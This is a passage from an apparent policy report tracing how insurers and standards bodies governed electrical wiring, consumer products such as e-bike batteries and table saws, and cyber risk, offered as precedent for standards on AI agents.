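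The delegates went through the existing rules clause by clause, reading mainly from the National Board's version because it was fuller. They referred their criticisms to a committee of seven instead of trying to write a code in two days. Three members represented insurance bodies, and the other four represented the electrical engineers, the lighting companies, the street railways and the architects. The manufacturers had no seat on the committee, whereas boilermakers later helped to write ASME's code. The conference's plan for its future meetings allowed manufacturers to speak but not to vote on rules, and General Electric's delegate supported this.

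The insurers also had a reason not to set standards too high. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that if the standards made wiring very expensive, people would stop building, and there would be "no money to pay insurance premiums".

The delegates debated Stone's complaint about tubes at length. Most thought plain iron pipe would do if the wire inside was well insulated. One delegate cited the Dakota, a New York building whose wires had lain in zinc tubes for twelve years without trouble. William Merrill, who represented the National Board, answered that even a poor method can last for years in one building. Rough edges inside a pipe could cut the insulation as workers pulled the wire through. In Merrill's statistics, current reaching iron pipes and other metalwork caused more burnouts than anything else, and in several cases the current had burned through a gas pipe and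 lit the gas.

The final code allowed plain iron or steel pipe if it was smooth inside, free of burrs and protected against rust. The wire needed an extra fibrous covering at least 1/32 inch thick, tough enough to withstand being pulled through the pipe. Builders no longer had to buy the patented tubes, and the code addressed Merrill's objection with requirements that an inspector could check before the wire went in.

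The street railways were less successful. Their delegate, Frank Ford, wanted permission to light buildings such as ferry houses and park pavilions from the trolley wires, with circuit breakers and lightning arresters for protection. Merrill replied that these devices might be reliable on a power station's switchboard, where an attendant looked after them, but would get no competent attention in a small mill. The code prohibited the practice except in the railways' cars, car houses and power stations.

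Before settling the text, the committee sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. Earley does not report how many replied or what changes resulted. The plan discussed at the conference was to ask local insurers, city electricians and similar people for criticism, and then sort the replies so the delegates could act on them quickly.

The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. According to its preface, delegates from nine associations had voted unanimously to recommend it. Three of the nine were insurance bodies, and the rest represented architects, electrical engineers, mechanical engineers, street railways, fire engineers and lighting companies. The associations themselves had not yet voted when the code went to press.

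### Two rules, from 1881 to 1897

New York's insurers required in 1881 that wires be "thoroughly insulated and doubly coated with some approved material". Inspectors could disagree about whether a wire met this rule, and had no test to settle it. By 1896 the National Board had a measurable requirement, which the 1897 code kept. A rubber covering had to be solid and at least 3/64 inch thick, with a substantial braid over it, and it could not readily carry fire. After two weeks in water at 70°F, three days in lime water and three minutes at 550 volts, the insulation still had to have a resistance of one megohm (a million ohms) per mile.

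Current is voltage divided by resistance, so at 550 volts a mile of wire that barely passed would leak 550 ÷ 1,000,000 of an ampere, or about half a milliampere, which is far too little to heat anything.

The 1881 rules did not mention fuses. A fuse is a strip of metal meant to melt and break the circuit before too much current overheats the wire. By 1896 fuses were common, and Brophy called them "little better than a delusion and a snare". Even the best could carry 75 to 175 percent more current than their rating. C. J. H. Woodbury of the American Bell Telephone Company had heard of a fuse marked 50 amperes that carried 140 for over six months. Jones had met an attendant in Chicago who thought that "50" on a fuse meant fifty lamps. Makers also used the number differently, some for the current the fuse would carry safely and others for the current that would melt it.

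One delegate proposed a special committee on fuses. The engineer A. E. Kennelly doubted that any committee could discover a better fuse. He thought the rules should specify how a fuse must perform, and that good manufacturers would then produce it.

The 1897 code largely took this approach. The number stamped on a fuse had to be about 80 percent of the highest current the fuse could carry indefinitely, and could not exceed the current permitted for the wire. For a rubber-covered No. 14 wire, a common size for lighting, the limit was 12 amperes. A fuse stamped 12 could therefore carry about 15 amperes (12 ÷ 0.8) indefinitely, and a larger current would melt it. The code's test for ordinary open fuses up to 500 amperes treated the current that melted the fuse in about five minutes as its melting point.

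Kennelly's figures can be used to check whether this margin was reasonable. He considered a wire safe if a person could keep a bare hand closed around it, up to about 122°F. The National Board's limits, including the 12 amperes for No. 14 wire, let a fully loaded wire become about 25°F warmer than the air. Heating rises roughly with the square of the current, so a wire overloaded by 25 percent would be about 39°F warmer than the air. On an 86°F summer day, it would reach about 125°F, just above Kennelly's limit.

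The fuse rule worked only as long as nobody changed the installation. An owner who replaced 16-candlepower lamps with 32-candlepower ones doubled the current in the wires, and the insurer would not find out. Jones had found fuses ten or fifteen times too large in fuse boxes. He suggested making fuse holders that would accept only the right size, which would have built the precaution into the product. Several delegates liked the idea, but the 1897 code did not require such holders.

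### Merrill's laboratory

A two-week soaking test is of little use to someone judging a coil of wire in a shop. Merrill gave the example of a man in Racine, Wisconsin, who reads the insulation rule but can't tell whether the wire he has in stock complies. The National Board therefore tested samples from markets around the country, published the names of makers whose wire fell short, and printed a list of approved wires in its rules.

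Stone objected to the list because a manufacturer could pass the test and then make worse wire. The conference's chairman, William Hammer, knew of makers who had done this to match a competitor's price. The delegates voted to remove the brand names from the rules, but the National Board's 1897 edition still included about 30 approved brands of wire. It also approved American Circular Loom, a brand of flexible tubing that Brophy had objected to including.

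Merrill already had his own laboratory. In 1893, as a young electrical engineer, he had inspected installations at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where about 160,000 bulbs lit the grounds. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair had no major electrical fire, though Earley writes that the jute facade of the electrical display often caught fire. With $350 of equipment, two employees and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a fire patrol station. It carried out its first test on March 24, 1894, and incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. Trout and colleagues cite the laboratory as a precedent for insurers who want standards for AI agents.

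By 1914 the laboratory had found a way to deal with Stone's objection. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a speech in which Merrill explained it. A manufacturer submitted a sample, which engineers tested in Chicago or New York. Their report then went to a council of 22 experts with long experience of such products in use, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. If the council approved, the laboratory's inspectors visited the factory, every day if necessary, to examine and test its products. They labeled only goods that matched the approved sample.

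The laboratory also retested labelled goods from some industries after months or years of use and scored their defects. It did about 60 percent of its work away from its own plant. Merrill considered it a fallacy to judge a factory's whole output by one sample, however careful the test.

The label meant that the man in Racine no longer had to test anything. It also helped careful manufacturers. When buyers can't tell good wire from bad, a maker who uses too little rubber can undercut one who uses enough, and Merrill argued that labels removed this pressure to lower quality. Inspectors covered about 1,000 factories in 1914. The laboratory had issued 40 million labels the previous year, up from a few thousand when the service began nine years earlier. These figures show how widely industry accepted the system, but they don't measure how many fires it prevented.

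Insurers helped to pay for the first laboratory, but today manufacturers pay for the testing and factory inspection of their own products. This gives a laboratory some reason to be lenient, particularly as UL now has competitors that certify products to the same standards. But manufacturers would have little reason to pay for a mark that inspectors had stopped trusting. UL is now three organisations. Two are nonprofits, one for research and one for writing standards. The third, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products and has been publicly traded since 2024.

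### How the code became law

The 1897 code already joined installation rules to product testing. For damp places such as breweries, it required an "approved" rubber covering and referred to the rule that contained the water test. The electrician then used the list of brands to decide what to buy. Modern editions do much the same by requiring listed equipment for many purposes, and electricians must install it according to the instructions that come with the listing. A good switch can still be dangerous in the wrong place, so the inspector checks both the mark and the installation.

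Some cities were enforcing electrical rules before the national code existed. Pittsburgh had an inspection bureau and printed the insurers' rules in a manual alongside its own ordinances. Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Merrill told the conference that nearly all municipalities and insurers' organisations had adopted the National Board's rules, though New York City had not. He admitted that people in many parts of the country were violating every clause of the rules every day.

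City governments could act against installers whom insurers could not. Brophy had little trouble with established contractors in Boston. The bad work came from men who charged less than a proper job would cost, didn't tell the insurers or the city about the work, and tried to hide it. An insurer could refuse to cover a building if it found such wiring, but it had no power over the man who installed it. Massachusetts was amending its law to deal with these installers.

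The insurers' rules were also better at protecting buildings than people. In the discussion of trolley current, Ford suggested keeping the wires out of reach but noted that this "would not make any difference in regard to fires". Nearly twenty years later, the federal Bureau of Standards' *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915) still found no generally accepted construction rules written with danger to life in mind. The Bureau drafted 293 rules to fill the gap, including rules for people who worked on power lines and in generating stations. It thought the fire code had done much to improve construction and had reduced the fire hazard, but it gave no fire statistics. Its view is plausible because it had consulted inspectors and companies all over the country.

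The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit, took over the National Electrical Code in 1911. In 1915 its electrical committee was revising the code every two years, and a new edition now appears every three years. Anyone may propose a change. Panels of specialists vote on the proposals, publish a draft, take comments and vote again. The panels and the committee that coordinates them have more than 500 members and alternates. The code has grown from 64 pages in its first edition to 901 in the 2020 edition.

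The code now has legal force in all 50 states. Most states adopt an edition statewide, often with amendments, but others, such as Missouri, leave the decision to cities and counties. Neighbouring places can therefore enforce editions published several years apart.

### Who may publish a privately written law

The NFPA holds the copyright in the code and sells it, although anyone who registers can read it free on the association's website. Public.Resource.Org, a small nonprofit that puts legal materials online, thought this was not enough and posted complete copies of hundreds of standards that governments had adopted by reference, including editions of the electrical code, so that people could download, search and copy them. In 2013 the NFPA, ASTM and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued it for copyright infringement in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*.

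The standards bodies argued that sales pay for the work of writing standards. They said that if anyone could give a standard away as soon as a government adopted it, the most useful standards would earn the least, and governments might have to write their own at public expense. Public.Resource.Org replied that nobody can own the law, and that citizens need to be able to quote and share the rules they must obey as well as read them on a screen.

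In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that governments had adopted as law. It held that posting them without charge or profit was fair use, the exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. The purpose was to inform the public about the law, and the text of a legal requirement has little of the creative character that copyright protects most strongly. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

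The argument about lost sales mattered most for the future of private standards. The court found the evidence of harm weak, even though the copies had been online for years. Standards bodies keep revising their work, and many professionals want the newest edition, which is often not yet the one in law. The ruling is therefore less of a threat to the NFPA than to a body that rarely revises its standards. It also doesn't settle how a court would treat a company that published adopted standards for profit.

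### Arc-fault breakers

A fuse or an ordinary circuit breaker reacts to excess current, but some electrical fires start without it. If a nail damages a cable or a connection works loose, current can jump the gap as an arc hot enough to ignite insulation or wood. The lamp or heater on the circuit still limits the current, so a breaker rated at 15 amperes may carry only 5 or 10 and stay closed.

An arc-fault circuit interrupter electronically monitors the pattern of the current. Household current in the United States reverses direction 120 times a second. An arc tends to go out briefly at each reversal and then start again, which leaves short flat stretches and irregular high-frequency noise in the current. When the device detects enough of this, it cuts the power. Vacuum cleaner motors and ordinary light switches also make small arcs, so UL 1699, the product standard, tests whether the device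 trips on dangerous arcs and ignores harmless ones.

The 1999 edition of the National Electrical Code required arc-fault protection for bedroom outlets in new homes from January 2002. Later editions extended the requirement to most other living areas, and then to kitchens and laundry rooms. Some states have narrowed it when adopting the code because of the cost and complaints about false trips.

Residential electrical fires fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of about 17,000, or 27 percent. The new breakers probably explain only part of this drop, because the requirement applied mainly to new houses and most Americans live in older ones. Suppose one home in six had the devices by 2019, which is probably generous. If those homes would otherwise have had a proportional share of the 63,000 fires, or about 10,500, preventing all of them would explain only about 60 percent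 of the drop.

The breakers' actual contribution must be much smaller. New wiring causes fewer fires than old wiring, early installations protected only the bedrooms, and many electrical fires don't start with an arc that the breakers can detect. If new homes had half the average fire rate and the breakers prevented half of the fires that would still have occurred, they would have prevented about 2,600 fires a year, or roughly 15 percent of the drop. Both halves are guesses, but under other reasonable guesses, most of the decline would still be due to other causes, such as the replacement of old wiring and safer appliances. Home fires of all kinds became less common over the same period.

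A better test would compare houses built just before the requirement with houses built just after it. Their wiring would be nearly the same age and quality, so a difference in their fire rates would be much stronger evidence about the breakers than the national totals.

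## Battery fires and table saw injuries under American product safety law

The National Electrical Code covers a building's wiring but very little of what people plug into it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles unsafe appliances and tools, and Congress has told the agency to leave the rules to private standards bodies wherever their standards work well enough.

Under section 7 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk and makers are likely to comply in substantial numbers. If either condition fails, the agency may write a mandatory standard. CPSC (2026) sets out the procedure in a proposed rule on batteries for electric bikes and scooters. The agency must publish a draft with an estimate of costs and benefits, and consider public comments. Before issuing a final rule, it must find that the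 benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk.

CPSC can use the power it used for hair dryers only where most makers already comply with a standard, so when many ignore one, it has to go through this longer procedure. In the meantime, it can act against particular products. Between January 2016 and November 2024, CPSC arranged 29 recalls of electric bikes, scooters and similar devices that overheated or caught fire. It also issued nine public warnings and sent the industry two letters.

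### Counting injuries

CPSC learns about common injuries mainly from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, which it chose as a statistical sample of the country. Coders for this program, the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, record the product involved in each injury. Each case represents several dozen in the national estimate.

Sampling hospital emergency departments works well for injuries as common as table saw cuts but badly for rare disasters. A fire may kill a whole family far from any hospital in the sample, and people who die at the scene never reach an emergency department. CPSC found 227 battery incidents in electric bikes, scooters and similar devices from 2019 through 2023, with 39 deaths and 181 injuries. It had investigated 212 of these incidents individually, while the hospital sample added only 12 and news reports three. The fire records that CPSC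 also used have no category for lithium-ion batteries, so the true number is probably higher.

### Hoverboards

A lithium-ion battery pack contains many small cells, each filled with a flammable liquid. A cell that overheats can start a chemical reaction that produces its own heat, called thermal runaway, and can set off neighbouring cells. Burning cells exceeded 1,000°C in Navy tests. A well-made pack has a circuit that disconnects the cells when the voltage, current or temperature goes out of range. The circuit can't stop a fire that starts with a manufacturing defect inside a cell, so the quality of the cells matters too.

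Hoverboards, two-wheeled boards that the rider controls by leaning, arrived in American shops in 2015, before anyone had written a safety standard for them. CPSC examined boards that had caught fire and found poor battery cells, bad workmanship and circuits that did not limit the temperature properly. From the start of December 2015 to mid-February 2016, it received reports of 52 fires in 24 states.

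On February 18, 2016, CPSC's compliance office told makers, importers and retailers that hoverboards should meet UL 2272, requirements that Underwriters Laboratories had just drafted, and that it might treat a board that fell short as a substantial product hazard. The agency had no rule for hoverboards, but importers now faced the risk of seizures and recalls. Amazon had asked its sellers the previous December for proof that their boards met existing battery and charger standards, and after the letter large retailers began to insist on UL 2272. In July, ten companies recalled about half a million boards.

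UL published the full standard in November 2016, about a year after the first wave of fires. A laboratory tests the battery, its protective circuit and the charger together, since a safe battery can still burn on the wrong charger. CPSC reports that the boards it examined afterwards had better cells and circuits. But fires continued, and UL revised the standard in 2019 and 2024.

A 2023 survey of shops found a laboratory's mark on 17 of 19 hoverboards and similar devices but on only 10 of 93 electric bikes. The bikes' own standard, UL 2849, dated only from 2020, and CPSC did not send their makers a letter like the 2016 hoverboard one until December 2022. The difference is consistent with the hoverboard letter and the retailers' demands having worked, though hoverboard makers had also had longer to comply. The survey may also overstate their compliance, because it covered only physical shops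 and about 80 percent of these devices are sold online.

### New York City's Local Law 39

Electric bikes spread quickly in New York City after the state legalised them in 2020. Delivery workers ride all day, so they need spare batteries. New York Daily News (2025) reports that many buy cheap knockoffs. Workers often charge their batteries at home, sometimes beside the only door. The city's fire department (FDNY) counted 104 battery fires and four deaths in 2021, and about 220 fires and six deaths in 2022.

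The mayor signed Local Law 39 in March 2023, and it took effect that September (THE CITY, 2023). It prohibits anyone from selling, leasing or renting out an electric bike or scooter unless an accredited laboratory has certified its battery and electrical system. A companion law banned batteries rebuilt from used cells. In 2024 the city council raised the fines and let the fire department enforce the sales ban alongside the consumer protection agency.

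The yearly counts since then are FDNY's, as reported in Streetsblog NYC (2025), FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2025), Wuthmann's *FDNY data shows lithium-ion battery fires on track to surpass last year's* (2026), and BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase*.

| Year | Fires | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268 | 150 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 99 | 6 |
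| 2025 | 292 | 51 | 1 |
| 2026, to early November | 406 | 70 | 9 |

The nine deaths for 2026 appear to leave out a fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, that killed six people on November 5. Gonella (2026), in *Lithium-ion battery caused Bronx fire that killed 11-year-old, FDNY says*, put the year's total at six on October 28, the day of the Bronx apartment fire. Three more members of the child's family died later, bringing the total to nine before the Sunset Park fire and 15 after it.

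UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the three standards that the law relies on, points to the fall in deaths from 18 to one within two years of the law. It also credits public education and a programme that let delivery workers trade in uncertified bikes. But deaths in a single city are a poor measure of a law, because a few fires account for most of them. In CPSC's national data, eight fires caused 24 of the 39 deaths. A single fire that killed a family in 2025 would have brought that year's total close to 2024's.

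The number of fires inside buildings is a steadier measure, and it did not clearly fall. *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that 33 percent of the fires in 2023 were outside buildings, which leaves about 180 inside. FDNY counted 144 indoor fires in 2024. By July 2025, 90 of that year's 138 fires had been indoors (Mixson, 2026, *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026*). If that share held for the rest of the year, 2025 had about 190 indoor fires and one death. Luck must explain part of the low death count, along with people keeping batteries away from exits. The law may still have made each bike safer, since national sales of electric bikes grew by 31 percent a year from 2018 to 2024.

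Mixson's figures also show that the increase in 2026 was mostly outdoors. By July the city had recorded 97 more fires than a year earlier, but only eight of those were inside buildings. Many of the others were in garbage trucks. Lebowitz counts 87 truck fires in 2026 and quotes battery specialists who think the cheap batteries of earlier years are wearing out at the same time.

Local Law 39 does little about those batteries because it regulates sales. Someone who bought an uncertified battery in 2021 may keep using it, and nobody has a list of the batteries in New York's apartments. States had a similar problem with old lap-seam boilers, but a boiler stays in one place, and an inspector could lower its permitted pressure. Nearly all electric bike batteries come from overseas, and a city inspector can fine a shop in Queens more easily than a website in another country. In the first few months,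 the consumer agency issued 82 summonses, all to local retailers, according to THE CITY.

The trade-in programme offered a way to remove unsafe batteries, but the city ended it after one year (The Riverdale Press, *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety*, 2026). In 2025 the city also sought the power to confiscate these batteries. *GET OUT* (Komanoff, 2026) argues for confiscating them and paying for it with a surcharge. Confiscation would hurt delivery workers most, because they would lose the means to earn a living unless they got a safe battery in exchange.

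### The proposed federal battery rule

A federal rule could stop uncertified batteries at the border, which a city can't do. CPSC's staff had a draft ready in January 2025. The commissioners agreed that the hazard needed attention but, according to Arnold & Porter (2025), disagreed about whether the White House had to review the rule first. The agency sent the draft for publication anyway. By June the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed only a note that its director had withdrawn the document. The Senate Commerce Committee complained in a letter that nobody had explained why.

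CPSC tried again and published the proposal on June 24, 2026. It would make the three UL standards mandatory, with some additions. A battery's case would have to resist ordinary household tools, because people have opened packs to replace cells. The pack would also have to block charging while it is still too hot from a ride, and withstand a charger with its positive and negative connections reversed.

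CPSC found that neither of section 7's conditions for relying on the existing standards was met, because the standards left some hazards uncovered and only about 45 percent of products seemed to comply. But it estimated that the rule would cost $146.5 million a year and bring benefits of $61.2 million, or 42 cents for every dollar spent. If electric bikes cause deaths at the same rate as electric scooters, and the records have missed most of those deaths, the benefits rise to $473 million, or $3.23 per dollar. A better count of fires would therefore do more than further engineering tests to settle whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

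The comment period closed on August 24, 2026. By November the proposal had not become a final rule, and the firefighters' union was still calling for mandatory federal standards, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Fire fighters' union pushes battery safety rules after deadly NYC fires* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would order CPSC to act, but the Senate has not. Makers would have 180 days to comply once the rule was final. Beveridge & Diamond's *Electric Scooters and e-Bikes* (2026) warns that the rule could override state and local requirements for the same hazard. New York might then be better protected from noncompliant imports but have less freedom to tighten its own law.

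### Table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. The National Consumers League estimates that the blades injure 54,850 Americans a year, about 4,000 of whom lose a finger or more, and puts the total cost to society at over $4 billion (Woodworking Network, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*).

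In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and woodworker, invented a device that prevents most of these injuries. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal, and the saw drives a metal brake into the teeth. The blade stops and drops below the table. The user usually gets a small nick and has to buy a new brake and often a new blade. Gass and his partners offered the device to the established saw makers, who did not adopt it. In 2004 the partners' company, SawStop, started selling its own saws.

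On April 15, 2003, Gass and others connected with SawStop also asked CPSC to require this kind of protection, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The agency took until October 2011 to open a rulemaking, which drew about 1,600 comments. It published a proposed rule in May 2017 and a revised one in November 2023.

The 2017 proposal set a performance test rather than requiring a particular device. A saw would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre a second. At that speed the probe travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 thousandths of a second, less time than a blade turning 4,000 times a minute takes to make a quarter turn. The saw therefore has to detect the contact and move the blade away almost at once.

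The saw makers' cheaper answer was an improved blade guard, made of separate parts that users can remove and refit, which their voluntary standard, UL 987, came to require. Section 7 would have prevented CPSC from writing a rule if the guard had been adequate and makers had fitted it widely. After CPSC staff looked at the injury data, the Commission provisionally concluded in 2017 that the guard did not deal with the problem. Woodworkers have to take the guard off for some cuts, and it cannot protect them while it is off.

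Opponents also objected to the cost. Carrier Management (2025) reports CPSC's estimates that the rule could add hundreds of dollars to the price of a saw and would prevent or lessen 49,000 injuries a year. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) criticizes the agency for not working out the costs for firms of different sizes or what they would pay for a patent licence.

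A rough calculation suggests that the rule would still have been worth its cost. If 54,850 injuries cost $4 billion, then 49,000 cost about $3.6 billion. Even if Americans bought a million table saws a year, which is probably too high, that is about $3,600 for each new saw once all the old ones had been replaced. The league's figure presumably includes a large sum for pain and lost quality of life, and some of the 49,000 people would still be hurt, though less badly. But even a quarter of this estimate would exceed an extra cost of several hundred dollars per saw.

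The patents were a more serious difficulty. SawStop held patents on the main ways of doing this, and when Bosch brought out a rival device, SawStop won an order in 2017 barring imports of the Bosch saws into the United States. A safety rule would therefore have made every other manufacturer depend on SawStop, whose founders had asked for the rule. SawStop promised in 2024 to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, but members of Congress from both parties continued to object. The minutes of the meeting where CPSC approved the revised proposal record a commissioner's questions to staff about their use of data that SawStop had supplied, as well as questions about injuries with the device (CPSC, 2023).

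That commissioner, Peter Feldman, later became acting chairman. On August 20, 2025, CPSC announced that it would drop the saw rule. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* quotes Feldman's objection to rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also urged CPSC to drop the rule. The formal notice appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on September 29. To adopt such a rule in the future, CPSC will have to start with a new proposal.

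### Why batteries and saws had different outcomes

Neither product has a mandatory federal standard of the kind CPSC proposed. But hoverboard makers had a standard and strong reasons to follow it within about a year, and New York has made certification compulsory for e-bikes. After more than twenty years, table saw makers can still legally sell saws that can't detect a finger. Retail Consumer Products Law (2025) notes that CPSC's Feldman moved the battery rule forward one day after announcing the end of the saw rule.

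Estimates of cost and benefit can't explain why the agency went ahead with batteries but gave up on a saw rule. Its main estimate for batteries put the costs at more than twice the benefits, while the estimates for the saw rule were much more favorable. The injury data were also better for saws, since hospitals see thousands of cut hands and few victims of battery fires.

The difference in who gets hurt probably mattered more. A woodworker who wants the protection can buy a SawStop, and one who declines it mostly risks his own fingers. Consumer choice is therefore a reasonable argument against a saw rule, though a weaker one when an employee or student uses someone else's saw. It hardly applies to battery fires, which can hurt a family living upstairs from someone else's charging bike. Because of the fires, battery rules also had the support of fire departments and firefighters, who had no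 such reason to campaign about saws.

Patents were another difference between the two cases. Any hoverboard maker could buy better cells and circuits from several suppliers and have the result tested, so retailers could demand certification and still have plenty of boards to sell. Because of the patents on blade-stopping technology, a chain that demanded it in table saws would have had to rely largely on one brand. Retailers were therefore much freer to pressure hoverboard makers, who were mostly new exporters from China. The saw makers were established companies that had long helped write their own standard, and they could offer a guard as an alternative.

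Two products are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. Patents can't account for all of the delay, since CPSC took eight years just to open the saw rulemaking. If CPSC still declines to act after the patents expire and any manufacturer can build the device without a licence, the patent objection will look less important than the cost of the saws and the influence of the companies that make them.

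## Computer security, where insurers were slow to produce a common standard

Boilers and table saws injured people in much the same ways for decades, so engineers had time to study each hazard and write a rule for it. Computer security hazards are less stable because software changes constantly and attackers look for a new way in when defenders close an old one. A single flaw can also affect thousands of firms that run the same program. AI agents have all of these problems, so computer security is the closest precedent for them. Insurers began selling cover for internet risks in 1997, but they did not widely insist on any particular precaution until they lost money on ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

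### From audits to questionnaires

The American insurer AIG underwrote one of the first cyber insurance policies, called Internet Security Liability, in 1997, when insurers had almost no loss records to set prices from. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes AIG's Ty Sagalow on how the company priced cover for attacks that knock a client's website offline. His team treated such an attack like a fire that had shut the business, asked technology executives how often it might happen and how long recovery would take, and ended up with "a complete guess". The policies still proved profitable, and around the turn of the century AIG reportedly had $100 million in sales and a loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes on claims) of only 11 percent.

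Some early insurers and brokers inspected their clients, as Hartford Steam Boiler had. The broker InsureTrust sent auditors to test clients' networks and advise on rebuilding them. AIG took 25 percent off the premium if the National Computer Security Association had certified the client's security. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses. Premiums for the 1997 policy started at $2,500 a year, according to getAbstract's summary of a book by Wolff, so for a small client paying that minimum, 30 percent would have covered only $750 of an expert's time.

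From about 2007, cyber insurers mainly covered data breaches. By then more than half of the US states had passed laws that made firms notify people whose data they had lost, and large firms bought insurance against the cost of notices and lawsuits. In 2018 the median loss ratio for this cover was 35 percent, against 62 percent for property and casualty insurance. Profits like these attracted more insurers, who competed by lowering prices and requiring less of clients. Firms bought from the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required precautions, and forms that clients filled in themselves largely replaced audits.

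### What insurers asked and how they set prices

To get a state's licence for a policy, an insurer must file the policy's wording, application form and pricing formula with the state regulator. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) used these filings to find out how insurers judged a client's security. They downloaded 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Many filings lacked some of the documents, but together they contained 34 different questionnaires and 69 pricing schedules. The researchers classified every question and pricing factor.

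Half of the questionnaires had 26 questions or fewer. Insurers asked how much personal data the client held and what kind, but asked very little about its computers and networks. They often asked whether the client had a security policy, but seldom what it said. They asked about two-factor authentication less often than about firewalls or antivirus software. One questionnaire mentioned an ISO standard, and none mentioned the Cybersecurity Framework that NIST had published in 2014.

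Only 39 of the 69 pricing schedules took the client's security into account. Slides that Romanosky and colleagues presented on the study describe a simple schedule that did not. The insurer assumed that 0.20 percent of its clients would suffer a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800, so its expected loss was $99.60 per client. It charged careful and careless clients the same $153, of which 35 percent was its margin.

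A California insurer did adjust its prices, multiplying the premium by 0.8 to 0.9 if the client had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.1 to 1.2 if the client did neither. On a base premium of $10,000, a client that did both paid $2,000 to $4,000 less a year than one that did neither, even if its security policy was poor.

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator how they set their prices. They used published surveys, their underwriters' judgment, prices from other kinds of insurance and competitors' prices. In a 2022 talk, *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky paraphrased the reliance on competitors as "We're using someone else's guess." One insurer admitted that it had not had any claims in three years. Another borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage other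 people's money.

The filings are incomplete for large clients, who often buy cover outside the state licensing system and negotiate the terms. Interviews with underwriters are better evidence of how insurers treated those clients.

### Why underwriters demanded so little

For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a global insurance market. They compared the answers with earlier studies, including the one by Romanosky and colleagues, interviews with 15 Swedish insurance professionals and an analysis of 70 claims. Policymakers had hoped that insurers would assess clients' security, reward good security with discounts, require it in contracts, help clients after an attack and learn from claims. Woods and Moore found that insurers did well only at helping clients after an attack, by paying for lawyers and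 investigators.

Brokers for large clients often arranged a meeting or a call with several underwriters instead of having the client fill in a form, and some of the underwriters' questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a client could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. Discounts for good security were small, and underwriters could not say what any single precaution was worth.

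Insurance contracts rarely required the client to take security measures. An exception was a policy that Columbia Casualty sold to Cottage Health System. The insurer refused to pay because Cottage had left systems on their factory settings and used software too old to receive security patches, although it had said otherwise in its application. It was the first case of its kind, and the common reaction in the market was that Cottage should have negotiated the security requirements out of the contract.

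Brokers contributed to the delay because they usually earn a percentage of the premium, and so earn more from broad cover with few obligations than from a cheaper policy with many. Discounts also gave clients little incentive to take precautions, since most precautions cost far more than the client would save on its premium.

The insurers could have solved this by agreeing on a minimum standard, but Woods and Moore think such an agreement would probably have broken competition law. New York's fire insurers made an agreement of this kind in 1881, nine years before the first federal antitrust statute.

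Insurers also kept their claims records to themselves. Most were willing to share, but the few that held most of the data regarded it as a competitive advantage. Ten breaches are too few for an insurer to tell which precautions matter, but fifty insurers with ten breaches each might have been able to tell by pooling their records.

The underwriters admitted that they were not rigorous, even though they had an interest in looking rigorous, and the filings support what they said. Still, nine interviews are a small sample, and underwriters may not describe their own practice accurately.

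### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files, then demand payment for the key. It hurt small firms as well as large ones, since any business that needs its files might pay. Woods and Wolff list the loss ratios, in percent, that insurers reported to American regulators. These are four of the larger ones.

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
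|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 28.6 | 27.7 | 61.0 | 76.9 | 53.8 |
| AIG | 36.1 | 55.4 | 100.6 | 130.6 | 47.6 |
| Travelers | 22.5 | 32.1 | 85.5 | 72.7 | 34.8 |
| Hartford Fire | 16.4 | 31.6 | 25.4 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

In 2021 AIG's cyber insurance claims cost $1.31 for every dollar of premium. Hartford Fire avoided heavy losses, but the typical large insurer's claims rose from about a quarter of premiums in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2021.

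Underwriters responded by raising prices and demanding *multi-factor authentication* (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone, so that a stolen or guessed password isn't enough to log in. Some insurers also required software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. The Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, now says that insurers require their clients to meet baseline security standards.

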